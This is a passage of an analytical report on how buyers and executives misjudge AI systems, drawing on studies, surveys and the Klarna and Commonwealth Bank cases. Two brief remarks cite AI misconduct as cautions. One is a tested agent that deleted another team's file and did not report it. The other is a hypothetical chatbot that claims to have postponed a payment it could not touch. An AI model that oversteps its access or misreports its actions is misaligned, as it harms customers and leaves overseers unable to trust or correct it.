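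These figures come from only 59 and 58 people. In an earlier, larger sample of 150 and 159, full adoption was also lower with the black box, but the best choice was no more common. Dreyfuss and Raux found signs that many people in that sample had misjudged which problems were harder for humans, so they told the later participants that one set was at grade-school level and the other at high-school level. The black-box description also made people expect less of the AI from the start, although the difference in full adoption remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Because the researchers changed the name, logo, wording and typing effect together, nobody can tell which change mattered.

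Chen and colleagues found that their companion video hardly changed how often people followed particular answers. Human-like presentation may have more influence on how widely people use a system than on whether they accept a given piece of advice. Consistent with this, people in the delegation experiment who met Morgan tended to think it was good at both kinds of problem or bad at both, while the black-box group's final opinions of the system's performance on the two kinds were unrelated.

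More than half of the participants chose selective adoption even with Morgan, so many people resist the tendency towards all-or-nothing thinking. Full adoption produced 1.2 fewer successes out of 20 than the best choice, while using no AI produced 4.3 fewer. However, full adoption's advantage over using no AI depends on the numbers the researchers chose. If the AI had got only 30 per cent of the easy problems right, full adoption would have produced 9.6 successes, fewer than the 10.1 from using no AI.

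### Rejecting a good system over an odd mistake

Projection can also put people off a system that would serve them well. ParentData, a website created by the economist Emily Oster, has a chatbot called Dewey. It finds the prepared question closest to the one a parent asks and shows the answer to it, which people have checked. The answers are good, but Dewey sometimes shows one that belongs to a different question. When a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, it might explain where in the car to install the seat, or discuss the best brand of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person could conceivably mistake the question for one about installation, and would hardly mistake it for one about baby food.

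Dreyfuss and Raux showed five real conversations with Dewey to 905 people who had young children, were expecting a child or were trying for one. The first three answers were useful and the last two were useless. Half of the participants saw useless answers that were understandable mistakes, and the other half saw odd ones. Other parents had rated the two kinds as equally unhelpful.

The odd mistakes reduced people's estimate of Dewey's accuracy by 80 per cent more than the understandable ones did, and their trust by 75 per cent more. Afterwards, everyone could choose a link to Dewey or to a collection of parenting articles. Of those who had seen odd mistakes, 39 per cent chose Dewey, compared with 49 per cent of the rest. Over the next three weeks, 1.3 per cent of the first group (about 6 people) and 3.3 per cent of the second (about 15) used it.

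An odd mistake by a human adviser suggests that the adviser wasn't listening. But Dewey picks the closest match using a measure of similarity that differs from a person's, so an odd mismatch is no better a guide to its general quality than an understandable one. The parents had little way of knowing this. Because Dewey picks from prepared answers, the result may not carry over fully to systems that write their own, where a bizarre answer could point to a deeper fault.

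Supervisors can catch odd mistakes more readily than plausible ones. A parent sees at once that advice about baby food doesn't answer a question about car seats, but the wrong exclusion in a well-written claims letter is much easier to miss.

A newer experiment suggests that people can tolerate odd errors under some conditions. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams from written instructions, with one, three or five errors. The errors fell either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success.

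Average bids fell from $0.27 to $0.24 to $0.21 as the number of errors rose. People who had seen the tool fail at simple diagrams bid $0.23 on average, compared with $0.25 for those who had seen it fail at complex ones. This difference was not statistically significant, and it was smaller than the researchers had expected. In a questionnaire, however, errors on simple diagrams lowered people's opinion of AI's usefulness more than errors on complex ones did.

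This is probably because the pattern was easy to spot. Participants saw the ten attempts roughly in order of difficulty, and then a summary of the results. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept a tool whose abilities are very unlike a human's, as long as they can predict what it can do. People trust a calculator's arithmetic even though they know it can't write a letter. The parents who saw Dewey make two unrelated mistakes had no such pattern to learn.

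A firm that distrusts an AI system too much also loses some of the benefit of later improvements. In Qi and Wang's mathematical model, people who underrate a system still gain when it improves, but more slowly, because they keep putting in more effort than the work needs.

### Expecting an AI's abilities to rise and fall together

Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments on projected difficulty covered only mathematics. A buyer also has to guess whether a system that is good at one subject will be good at another, and people seem to expect more consistency across subjects from an AI than from a person. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 American online workers answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, the workers estimated their own score and the score of either another person or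 an AI system. Two thirds of them then saw the true scores. The researchers had chosen AI models that were about as accurate as the people in each subject.

Workers who saw no scores expected the AI to get 3.0 more questions right per set than they did, and another person to get only 0.8 more. Those who saw the scores still expected the AI's results in the four subjects to rise and fall together much more than a person's, although the true patterns were nearly the same. As a result, when the AI was weak, workers lowered their estimates in all four subjects after the first round, even in mathematics and video games, where their estimates had already been too low on average.

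With feedback, workers learned that the AI was better at some subjects than others, but they underestimated the differences. Even after 16 sets, they rated an accurate AI about 0.6 questions higher than an equally accurate person.

Human projection can't fully explain why one good answer leads people to believe in an AI's general ability. If they treated the AI exactly like a human colleague, they would expect it to have specialities. They seem to assume that the tasks humans find hard are also hard for AI, but not that AI specialises as humans do. The director of an insurer might know that a good lawyer may be hopeless at pricing risk, and still expect an assistant that drafts contracts well to price risk well too.

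In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) measured how much people's impression of an AI system carries over from one task to the next. They gave 240 people a simulated assistant that checked grammar (right 30 per cent of the time), planned a day's travel (60 per cent) and answered questions about pictures (90 per cent). Participants did ten rounds of each task, in varying order, and saw the correct answer after every round.

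People whose estimate of the assistant's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next about 3 points higher. Someone who finished the picture questions believing the assistant was right 80 per cent of the time would therefore start travel planning with an estimate about 12 points higher than someone who finished the grammar task at 40 per cent. The impression also wore off slowly, because within a task people revised their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required.

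Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational because the three tasks were unrelated, which is too strict a standard for real systems. A new model is usually better than its predecessor at most things, so doing well at one job is some evidence that it will do well at others. The mistake is to rely on that evidence instead of testing the model on the job in question, particularly when the test would be easy to run.

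### Newer models and more experienced users

The best-known evidence of AI's uneven ability is a 2023 field experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and others gave management consultants access to GPT-4. According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), GPT-4 substantially improved the consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. The experimenters called the boundary between the two kinds of task the "jagged technological frontier", a name that has stuck. Models have improved enormously since GPT-4, so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest as a guide to what AI can do. It remains relevant because it showed that highly trained professionals could not reliably see where the boundary lay.

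Gans uses a bridge to explain why better models might not make the boundary easier to see. The pylons are tasks that a model can do reliably, and the spans are the gaps between them, where it has to extrapolate. Half the spans are 2 metres long, and the other half are 8 metres long and sag. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80 per cent of the way on the long ones, so the average span underfoot is 6.8 metres (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8). A test that gives every gap equal weight will therefore make the model look safer than its users find it.

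Doubling the number of pylons halves the spans to 1 and 4 metres. The bridge is much safer, but the traveller still spends 80 per cent of the way on the longer, weaker spans. A model can likewise improve everywhere and remain just as uneven relative to its average. The unevenness does less damage as the average rises, and at some point even the longest span is safe enough. Gans's argument is also purely theoretical, and developers don't have to improve a model evenly. A company that trains its model on the tasks customers complain about will reduce its worst weaknesses first.

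*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) found that, as of July 2026, models had overtaken human experts on a broad range of well-specified tasks, but people were still better at staying reliable over long tasks and knowing how sure to be of an answer. It also listed genuine novelty as a human strength, a claim that is harder to defend after the mathematical proofs of the following autumn.

Most experiments on people's expectations used much older systems, or none at all:

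| Study | What people or researchers were judging |
|---|---|
| Kelly and colleagues | Variants of UnifiedQA and Zero-shot-CoT, in January 2023 |
| Vafa and colleagues | Eight models from Alpaca to GPT-4 |
| Dreyfuss and Raux | ChatGPT 3.5 from August 2023, and Dewey's conversations from early 2024 |
| Biswas and colleagues | Answers the researchers had scripted |
| Anthis and colleagues | Errors the researchers had placed |

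These studies therefore provide little evidence about which tasks are hard for AI systems in late 2026. They are better evidence about how people reason, which may change more slowly than the models.

Using AI more doesn't automatically correct that reasoning. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, had 300 Americans make economic choices, such as how much to bet at given odds or give to a stranger, and then predict what an AI chatbot would choose on a user's behalf. In every problem, the average prediction was closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Individuals also expected the chatbot to choose much as they had, so a cautious executive may assume that an AI agent will be cautious with the firm's money. People with more experience of generative AI did not appear to predict its choices any better.

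How people use their experience may matter more. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), which uses "fluency" to mean skill in using AI, compared the conversations of skilled and unskilled users. Skilled users had more failures, and 64 per cent of their conversations showed at least one sign of failure, but they also attempted more complex tasks. Of their failures, 59 per cent were visible, compared with 12 per cent for the least skilled users. Skilled users refined their requests and examined the answers critically, while novices tended to accept what they got. These are correlations, and critical people may become skilled faster. Still, when staff who are new to a system report no problems with it, their manager should consider that they may have missed some.

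Improving an AI can lead people into mistakes, as He and colleagues show with a mathematical model of people who underestimate how far an AI's choices differ from what they would want. Suppose a manager can set a budget by repeating last year's figure, which is typically wrong by 10 per cent, or by leaving it to an AI that is typically wrong by 21 per cent. The manager thinks the AI's error is half its true size, or 10.5 per cent, and so repeats last year's figure. A new version of the AI reduces the true error to 19 per cent. The manager now estimates it at 9.5 per cent and lets the AI set the budget, so the typical error in the budget rises from 10 to 19 per cent. Once the AI's true error falls below 10 per cent, using the AI is the right decision, even though the manager still overrates it.

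## How executives judge and buy AI systems

Psychologists mostly study online workers, students and museum visitors, who rarely decide what a company will buy. Executives have more practice at weighing advice, and they employ specialists who can check a supplier's claims. But they also hear more sales pitches and see less of the work a system will do. There is little research on executives themselves, and most of it consists of surveys.

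### Evidence from executives

*Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025), published in the *Harvard Business Review*, describes one of the few experiments on executives. More than 300 managers and executives forecast Nvidia's share price a month ahead. Some then discussed the question with colleagues while the others consulted ChatGPT, and everyone forecast again. Those who had consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic and more overconfident, and their forecasts were worse than those of the people who had talked to colleagues.

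The result on accuracy is weak evidence, because whether optimism about a single volatile share proves right depends heavily on how the price happens to move. The discussions between colleagues may also have made them more cautious, in which case ChatGPT caused only part of the difference. And since nobody can reliably forecast a share price a month ahead, we can learn little from the experiment about questions that have a findable answer. The rise in confidence is stronger evidence, because a conversation about Nvidia's prospects gave the executives little reason to be surer of their forecasts.

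Surveys cover many more people but record only what they say. *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026) reports a survey of 5,002 workers who use AI, conducted by the research and media company Charter. A third of the managers and executives said they trusted AI over their own judgement, compared with 16.3 per cent of employees. *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) links a similar twofold gap to "cognitive offloading", or leaving mental work to a tool. A less worrying explanation is that executives must often make decisions on subjects they know little about. For example, a chief executive may well be right to trust a system over her own reading of Brazilian tax law.

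Executives also rate their companies' use of AI more highly than their staff do. Asana, which sells software for managing work, asked 1,000 Australian leaders and office workers to score their organisation's use of AI out of 100. Executives gave an average of 75.2 and workers 58.2 (Lagonsin, 2026, *Australian executives & workers split on AI progress*). The gap was about 12 points in organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees and about 23 points in larger ones. Executives in larger organisations may see less of the daily work, which could explain the wider gap. But Asana didn't independently measure how well the systems were doing, so the workers may have been too gloomy.

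Part of the gap probably reflects real differences in what AI does for each group. *Bosses say using AI has shrunk their working day* (Cawley, 2026) reports that most ordinary workers have not had the same experience. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), a much larger American survey of 38,375 adults, found that the time people say they save with AI rises steeply with seniority. The 9 per cent of workers who reported saving eight hours a week or more accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. Senior people also use AI more. In the Gallup data that Makridis (2026) analysed in *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, just over 40 per cent of senior leaders were frequent users by early 2026, about twice the share among staff who manage nobody.

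Executives and workers may therefore both be describing their own jobs accurately. An executive goes wrong when she assumes a system that saves her a day a week will do the same for the claims department.

### The work that executives do themselves

Much of an executive's work is drafting, summarising and discussing, which are among the things language models do best. Kemp (2026) reports for Gallup in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* that frequent users of AI spend less time searching and writing than before, but most notice no change in collaboration or mental effort.

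Drafting an email is close to an ideal job for a language model. Many different versions would work, and good prose is a large part of what makes one better than another. An executive who asks for a draft also already knows what she wants to say, so if it gives the wrong date for a meeting, she corrects it in seconds and may not remember it as an error.

Errors do even less harm when an executive uses an assistant for discussion. If it raises ten objections to a merger and only two are any good, she can use those two and ignore the rest, whereas a system that decided only two in ten insurance claims correctly would be useless. Summaries are riskier than she may realise, because people usually ask for a summary of something they have not read. She will notice a clumsy sentence but not a missing paragraph about a lawsuit, much as readers in a study by Park and colleagues overlooked most of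 the missing steps in an AI's explanations.

The number of outputs matters too. If an assistant makes a mistake in one draft in twenty and the executive uses it for five emails a day, she will find a mistake about once every four working days and fix it before anyone else sees it. At the same error rate, the insurer with 400 claims letters a day will send 20 faulty ones to customers who may not know their policies well enough to object. The executive's good experience with emails is therefore weak evidence about the letters.

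Many executives seem to distinguish their own experience with AI from their company's results. Dynamic Business' *AI is helping executives personally. Most don’t think it’s helping the business*, published in August 2026, describes this split in research by the recruitment firm Page Executive. In Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), the researcher Mark Ma explains that management's optimism about AI has no measurable link to productivity. Fortune also covered a National Bureau of Economic Research study that drew on surveys of 6,000 executives in countries including the United States, Britain and Germany. Thousands of them saw no effect on productivity or employment.

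These answers suggest that not all executives are dazzled by AI, and they are more sober than what companies tell investors. The same article cites a *Financial Times* analysis of earnings calls, in which 374 companies in the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, mentioned AI between September 2024 and 2025. Most of them described its effects on the firm as entirely positive. Executives have good reasons to sound more confident to shareholders than in a survey, so their public enthusiasm is a poor measure of what they believe.

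A lack of measured gains doesn't show that the systems work badly. A company may have bought a good system but used it for the wrong work, or failed to change anything else to take advantage of it.

### Knowledge of AI and enthusiasm for it

Executives who know more about AI may not be more eager to use it. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found that consumers and students with lower AI literacy were more receptive to AI, meaning more inclined to use it. They used multiple-choice tests to measure AI literacy, which they define as objective knowledge of how AI works and where companies use it.

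In one study, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test of their knowledge of AI, then rated four writing assignments, including a poem about falling in love in Venice, on a scale from 1 (would not use an AI tool) to 5 (would hand in its work unchanged). On average, students with ten more correct answers on the test gave ratings about half a point lower. In another study, of 401 online workers, those who knew less about AI reported using it more over the previous six months, and differences in general knowledge or in openness to new technology did not explain the pattern.

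Tully and colleagues argue that AI seems more magical to people who don't know how it works, at least when it does something that appears to need human qualities. Someone who thinks judging a joke takes a human sense of humour will be awed when a program does it, while someone who knows that a program can pick up patterns from thousands of rated jokes will be less impressed. A survey of about 1,000 Americans supported this explanation. Those who knew less about AI rated it as more magical, and these ratings statistically accounted for part of their greater preference for AI over a human.

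The best test of the theory gave different people different kinds of tasks to consider. People who knew less about AI were more willing than those who knew more to use it for tasks that seemed to need distinctly human qualities, but less willing to use it for tasks that seemed to need only abilities such as logic or calculation. If executives react the same way, those who know little about AI will be too eager to buy a system that talks to customers and too slow to buy one that matches invoices to orders.

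People who knew less about AI wanted to use it more, even though they rated it as less capable and feared it more. Directors who are excited about an AI system may therefore give a modest estimate of its accuracy, and correcting that estimate might do little to reduce their excitement.

None of the participants in these studies were spending a company's money. Tully and colleagues also did not test whether teaching people about AI reduces their enthusiasm for it, so wariness of AI may have led people to read more about it, rather than the reverse. The only executives studied were 36 at a large European insurer, who were asked which customers they would target with new AI products. All 36 chose customers who knew more about AI, the group that Tully and colleagues would expect to be harder to win over. The executives may have had other reasons, such as believing that those customers are richer,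 but their unanimity suggests that people do not learn from business experience alone that customers who know less about AI are more receptive to it.

### What suppliers call their systems

Executives usually hear or read a description of an AI system before they see it work. Suppliers often sell AI agents as "teammates" or "digital employees". Managers expect a new employee to ask when unsure, remember last week's correction and admit mistakes. An AI system may do some of these things, but the buyer can't tell which from the word "employee". For instance, the agent in Gray Swan's tests that deleted another team's file finished its task without mentioning the deletion.

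Placani (2024), in *Anthropomorphism in AI*, argues that anthropomorphic language is itself part of the hype about AI. Placani defines hype as misrepresenting and inflating what AI can do, and describing a system in human terms does this whenever it attributes a trait the system lacks. The speaker may be wrong about a fact, or may draw a conclusion from too little evidence, like someone who decides that a robot is friendly because it waved.

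Placani's argument is weaker for one of the examples it uses. In 2018 the *New York Times* wrote that the chess program AlphaZero had won "by thinking smarter, not faster". Placani objects that such language conceals the limitations of these programs and how they work. But AlphaZero had beaten the reigning computer champion, so readers who took the article literally would still have been right about how well it played chess. A human description does more harm when the buyer has no results and relies on the description instead.

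In another example, health professionals assessed answers to 195 questions from patients. They rated 45 per cent of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with less than 5 per cent of physicians' answers. Placani regards this as anthropomorphism, since empathy involves sharing another person's feelings. The raters may have meant only that the text was kind, which is useful to a clinic that wants kinder letters. But kind text doesn't show that the system will worry about a patient who stops writing, as a kind doctor would.

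Describing AI in human terms can also make a buyer expect too little. Placani notes that such terms can obscure the unique potential of artificial systems. A manager looking for a "digital claims clerk" will probably imagine it working through the day's post, and may never think to have it reread 50,000 closed claims to find every one that involved a certain exclusion.

Suppliers have a commercial reason to keep their products somewhat mysterious. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025), a summary for marketers of research by Tully and colleagues, suggests that emphasising the "magic" of AI can encourage people to adopt it but may also lead them to overestimate it.

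Regulators sometimes act when giving a product a human job title amounts to a claim about its performance. DoNotPay, an American company, sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission announced a complaint alleging that the service was not an adequate substitute for a human lawyer's expertise. According to the complaint, the company had never tested whether its "AI lawyer" performed at a human lawyer's level when it drew up documents and gave advice, and had not employed any lawyers to check the quality and accuracy of its legal features.

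DoNotPay settled, and the FTC's commissioners approved the final order 5–0 on 16 January 2025. The company had to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. Under the order, it also needs adequate proof before it can tell customers that the service works as well as a human lawyer. According to the FTC's summary of the case, the proposed ban also covered claims about replacing any professional service.

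The order allows DoNotPay to compare its product with a lawyer if it can prove the comparison. Subscribers could not have known from reading a well-worded legal letter that no lawyer had checked the service, and the order came years after some of them had signed up. A company considering a "digital accountant" can avoid the same position by asking the supplier who tested it against accountants, on what work, and with what results.

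### The demonstration and the executive's own trial

In a demonstration, the buyer sees the system complete a task, often with a running commentary such as "I've checked the policy and found the relevant exclusion". The buyer usually does not see how many attempts the supplier made beforehand, which tasks it left out, or how much it tidied the data. If a system does a job properly half the time and the supplier records five attempts, there is a 97 per cent chance (1 − 0.5⁵) that at least one will be good enough to show. The buyer would learn from that recording that the system can do the job, but would learn almost nothing about how often it does.

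A live demonstration is somewhat better evidence, particularly if the buyer brings the task, but the audience may still accept the commentary as proof of the work. People who hear that the system has checked a policy tend to picture a person checking it. To verify the claim, someone has to look at which document the system opened and whether that document contains the exclusion the system cites.

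Executives then often try a system themselves. This is harder for a supplier to stage, and the executive can ask whatever she likes. But she will probably ask about things that interest her, such as the company's strategy or a speech she has to give. Few questions about strategy have an answer she can check, so she is likely to judge the reply by how sensible and well organised it sounds.

An executive who tries a chatbot on her phone may not be testing the product she is being offered. The chatbot and a software supplier's claims system may have different instructions and access to different records, even if they use the same underlying model. Using the chatbot can't show her whether the claims system is much better, because it can look up the customer's policy, or much worse, because the supplier chose a cheaper model.

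### The pilot and the contract

A pilot, in which some staff use the system on real work for a few weeks, is the first step that can show how often the system succeeds, but the result depends on which cases it includes. Suppose 85 per cent of an insurer's claims are simple and 15 per cent are complicated, and the system makes mistakes in 1 per cent of the simple claims and 20 per cent of the complicated ones. If the insurer cautiously limits the pilot to simple claims, it will find an error rate of 1 per cent. If it then uses the system for all claims, the rate will be 3.85 per cent (0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 20). At 400 claims a day, that means mistakes in about 15 claims instead of the expected 4.

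The results of a trial also depend on who takes part. Volunteers tend to be keen, and the supplier's engineers may quickly fix problems that would otherwise last for weeks. A steering committee often sees only a summary of hours saved and user satisfaction. Both figures can look good even if the system makes serious mistakes, because staff save the most time on letters they do not check. Fluent output makes this worse by giving staff fewer reasons to check.

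Pilots can also make a system seem worse than it is. Executives often hear that a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that 95 per cent of AI pilots fail. Makridis traced the figure to a report by a group called Project NANDA. The report drew on public information about more than 300 projects, interviews at 52 organisations and a survey of 153 senior leaders at conferences. The figure refers to organisations in that sample that saw no measurable return from generative AI. It does not show that 95 per cent of the systems failed to do their jobs. For example, a system that drafts good letters will bring no measurable return if the company goes on paying the same people to write them.

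Some AI pilots may disappoint because of how the company managed them. In Makridis's data, employees who said their organisation had a clear AI strategy were about 27 percentage points more likely to use AI several times a week. This is a correlation, and people who use AI a lot may pay more attention to the strategy. Still, a company can't judge software well from a pilot that nobody explained to the staff.

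Buyers have usually formed an opinion of the system before the contract arrives, and may read it mainly for the price. The words "digital employee" on a website do not commit the supplier to anything a good employee would do. The buyer may not know what error rate the supplier promises, who pays for a wrongly refused claim, or whether the supplier can replace the underlying model without notice, unless the contract covers these points. A replacement model may be better overall but worse at the one job the pilot tested.

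A detailed, well-written proposal is no longer strong evidence that a supplier has competent people who have spent time on the buyer's problem, because suppliers can now have a language model write one in minutes. The buyer's staff may use another model to summarise the proposal for the board. The directors could then approve a purchase after reading only fluent text about the system, without any figures on how often it makes mistakes.

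### Misjudging progress and misjudging reliability

People can overrate an AI system even though most people have recently expected too little of AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it.

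Todd, a writer on AI, predicted that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. They reached 94 per cent by September. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median forecast for AI solving an open problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

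By Todd's count, leaders of AI companies were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, and they were only slightly so. Someone who assumed that whatever they predicted for six months ahead would take six to 18 months would have done well. Todd did not score the executives who buy AI systems, so his results can't show whether those executives expect too much or too little.

Forecasts of AI progress have sometimes been close. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts for several tests with the results. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent and the result was 40.7. For OSWorld, which tests simple tasks on a computer, the forecast was 60 per cent and the result 72.6. The largest miss was an underestimate of 20 points on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills.

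People also disagree more about what AI will be able to do than about what it can do now. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed American adults and the staff of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The two groups had similar views of what AI can already do, but 91 per cent of the staff expected it to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of the public. More than half of the staff thought that by then it could do at least 80 per cent of their current work, compared with 5 per cent of American workers who thought the same about their own work.

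This agreement is some evidence against the idea that the public greatly overestimates current AI. But it concerns what AI can do in general, and a buyer needs to know how often a particular system does a particular job correctly. People who agree about AI's general abilities can still have very different experiences with it at work. Among American adults who use AI in their jobs, 26 per cent said that it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 59 per cent of Anthropic's staff, many of whom presumably have jobs better suited to AI.

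The same person can underestimate how fast AI will improve and overestimate how reliable a current system is. Imagine a director who said in early 2025 that no AI would solve a famous mathematical problem in her lifetime, and who in the same week bought a claims system she believed was right 99 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 95 per cent. Because she expects little progress, she might sign a five-year contract for a system that better ones will soon overtake. She might also dismiss the clerk who checks the letters, because she thinks the system makes fewer errors than it does.

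Correcting one of these mistakes does not correct the other. If she reads Todd's article and comes to expect far more from AI by 2030, she still won't know that her current system misapplies an exclusion in one letter in twenty. If an audit then reveals that error rate, she would be wrong to assume that next year's system will make errors at the same rate.

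## Deciding which jobs to hand to an AI system

Business leaders are most likely to mistake an AI system's fluency for the ability to do a job when the job consists largely of talking. Call-centre agents spend most of the day in conversation, and their managers review their work mainly by listening to recordings or reading chats. An AI system that can hold the same conversations may therefore seem able to replace them. Matching invoices to orders involves hardly any talking, so a finance director is less likely to conclude from a chatbot's fluency that it can do that work.

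In *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*, Sellers (2026) recalls a forecast by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that customer support would be "totally gone". Sebastian Siemiatkowski, who runs the Swedish bank and pay-later company Klarna, went further. Klarna used an AI-generated version of him to present its results, which he said was to prove that AI could ultimately replace all jobs (Fortune, 2024). The presentation showed investors that software could deliver a presentation, but not whether it could decide whom to lend to or which markets to enter, which are much more important parts of a chief executive's job.

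### The parts of a service job

Suppose a customer of a pay-later company returned a €120 coat two weeks ago. The shop has not registered the return, and the company will take her payment tomorrow. Settling her complaint takes five kinds of work, and someone reading the chat afterwards can judge some of them much better than others.

| Part of the job | In the case of the coat | What the chat reveals |
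|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Understanding the complaint and replying clearly and politely | Nearly everything |
| Finding the facts | Looking up the order, the parcel's route and the shop's records | What the system told her, but not whether it matches the records |
| Authority to act | Postponing the payment | Whether the system promised to do it, but not whether it did |
| Handling exceptions | Noticing that the parcel went to the wrong warehouse, so the usual advice to wait for the shop won't help | Little, unless this case happened to be an exception |
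| Follow-up | Checking a week later that the shop has registered the return | Nothing, because it happens after the chat ends |

A system with no access to the payment software can still write "I've postponed your payment", and the customer will probably thank it. With the right access, the same model might actually postpone the payment and check on the return a week later.

Exceptions are also rare, so a manager who reads only a few chats may see none at all.

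A guide in the trade publication CX Today recommends using AI to answer questions about due dates, order status and standard return policies, and giving customers quick access to a person when they dispute a charge, need an exception, complain or are in distress. This is a sensible starting point, but the guide relies on Klarna's public statements rather than measured error rates. A current system with the right permissions may settle many disputes correctly, and it can still get a due date wrong if the account data are outdated.

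### An invented contact centre

Suppose a company has ten people answering 10,000 customer contacts a month. It introduces an AI system, and 8,000 of the monthly contacts now end without a transfer to a person. Contact centres call this an 80 per cent containment rate. The manager decides to keep two of the ten people for the other 2,000 contacts.

However, the system does not solve the problem for 1,500 of the 8,000 customers, who come back and insist on a person. The system has therefore settled 6,500 contacts, and the staff have to handle 3,500, which is 75 per cent more than the 2,000 the manager planned for.

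The shortage is worse than it looks from these numbers, because the contacts that reach people tend to take longer. Suppose the 6,500 that the system settled used to take the staff 5 minutes each, and the other 3,500 took 15. The ten people then spent 85,000 minutes a month on contacts, or 8,500 each. The remaining 3,500 contacts still take 52,500 minutes, enough work for just over six people. The system may be well worth buying, but it does the work of nearly four people and the manager has cut eight jobs.

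The manager could go on believing the 80 per cent figure for some time, because the records may count a customer who chats on Monday and telephones on Thursday as two separate contacts, one of them a success for the system. Unsuccessful chats may also be as polite as successful ones and end with the same thanks. Even the figure of 6,500 counts everyone who stayed away as satisfied, when some may have given up. But some people who come back have a new question, and counting them as failures would understate the system's performance.

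### Klarna's customer service

Klarna launched an AI assistant for customer service, built on OpenAI's technology, in early 2024. OpenAI reported that in its first month the assistant held 2.3 million conversations, two thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, and did the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers resolved their issues in under 2 minutes, down from 11. They were as satisfied as with human agents, and repeat inquiries fell by 25 per cent.

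The fall in repeat inquiries is the best evidence that the assistant worked, because repeat inquiries come from the returning customers whom the manager in the invented example overlooked. The satisfaction score is harder to interpret, since the assistant probably got more of the easy questions. The figure of 700 agents seems to measure the volume of chats. If 700 people split 2.3 million chats a month, each would handle about 150 per working day. At 11 minutes per chat, they would have to hold three or four at once. That is plausible for typed chats, but the figure is little evidence that the assistant could do the rest of an agent's job.

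In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". Klarna began recruiting people for flexible, remote customer service work so that customers could always reach a person. EMARKETER's *Klarna backtracks AI customer service plans* calls this a "sharp reversal", but CX Dive reported that the chatbot was still handling two thirds of inquiries, the same share as at its launch. Klarna told Fortune (2025) that it was still "AI-first" and, apart from these freelance agents, was not replacing employees who left. By November the chatbot was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved about $60 million, according to CXM (2025).

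The poor quality Siemiatkowski mentioned may have come partly from the thousands of agents Klarna used through outsourcing companies, so his remark does not establish that the chatbot gave bad answers. He went on to promise investment in human support, and one aim of the new recruitment was to replace those agents.

By February 2026 Siemiatkowski was describing two levels of service. In a podcast interview that CX Dive summarised, he said AI would be the cheap service that everyone gets, suited to questions such as "did I pay Klarna?", while human contact would be a "VIP experience". Klarna was recruiting some agents from its own customers, and he said satisfaction with them was "through the roof". He also said nobody had lost a job when the assistant arrived, because the agents worked for outsourcing companies that moved them to other work. CX Dive had earlier reported that Klarna laid off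 workers.

Klarna still intends to shrink. Siemiatkowski told Reuters that he expected its workforce to fall from about 3,000 at the time to fewer than 2,000 by 2030, but that a growing share of employees would be supporting customers (Mukherjee, 2026, *Sweden's Klarna surpasses $1 billion in fourth-quarter revenue*). In customer service, the company has settled on something close to selective adoption, although Siemiatkowski had once said that AI could "already do all of the jobs that we, as humans, do".

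### Commonwealth Bank's job cuts

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 roles. According to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*, 45 of them were customer service jobs that the bank planned to replace with an AI voice bot on its inquiries line. Cyber Daily's *CBA rolls back AI-related job cuts following union and worker backlash* (2025) quotes the bank as saying at the time that it was "automating simple queries".

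The union took the bank to the workplace relations tribunal in August, complaining that the bank was not being open about call volumes. The bank had said the bot reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The union said calls were rising, and that the bank had to offer overtime and tell team leaders to answer the phones, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*.

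Both sides could have been right about the bot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff took 20,000 calls a week before the bot was introduced. If the bot answers 2,000 calls a week but customers make 3,000 more, staff will have 21,000 to take. The bot would have done what the bank hoped, but the bank would still need more staff than before.

The bank's own figure of 2,000 calls a week also seems too small to justify cutting 45 jobs. It works out to about 44 calls per person, or nine a day. That would be a very light load for someone who answers simple queries full time, unless the jobs included a lot of other work.

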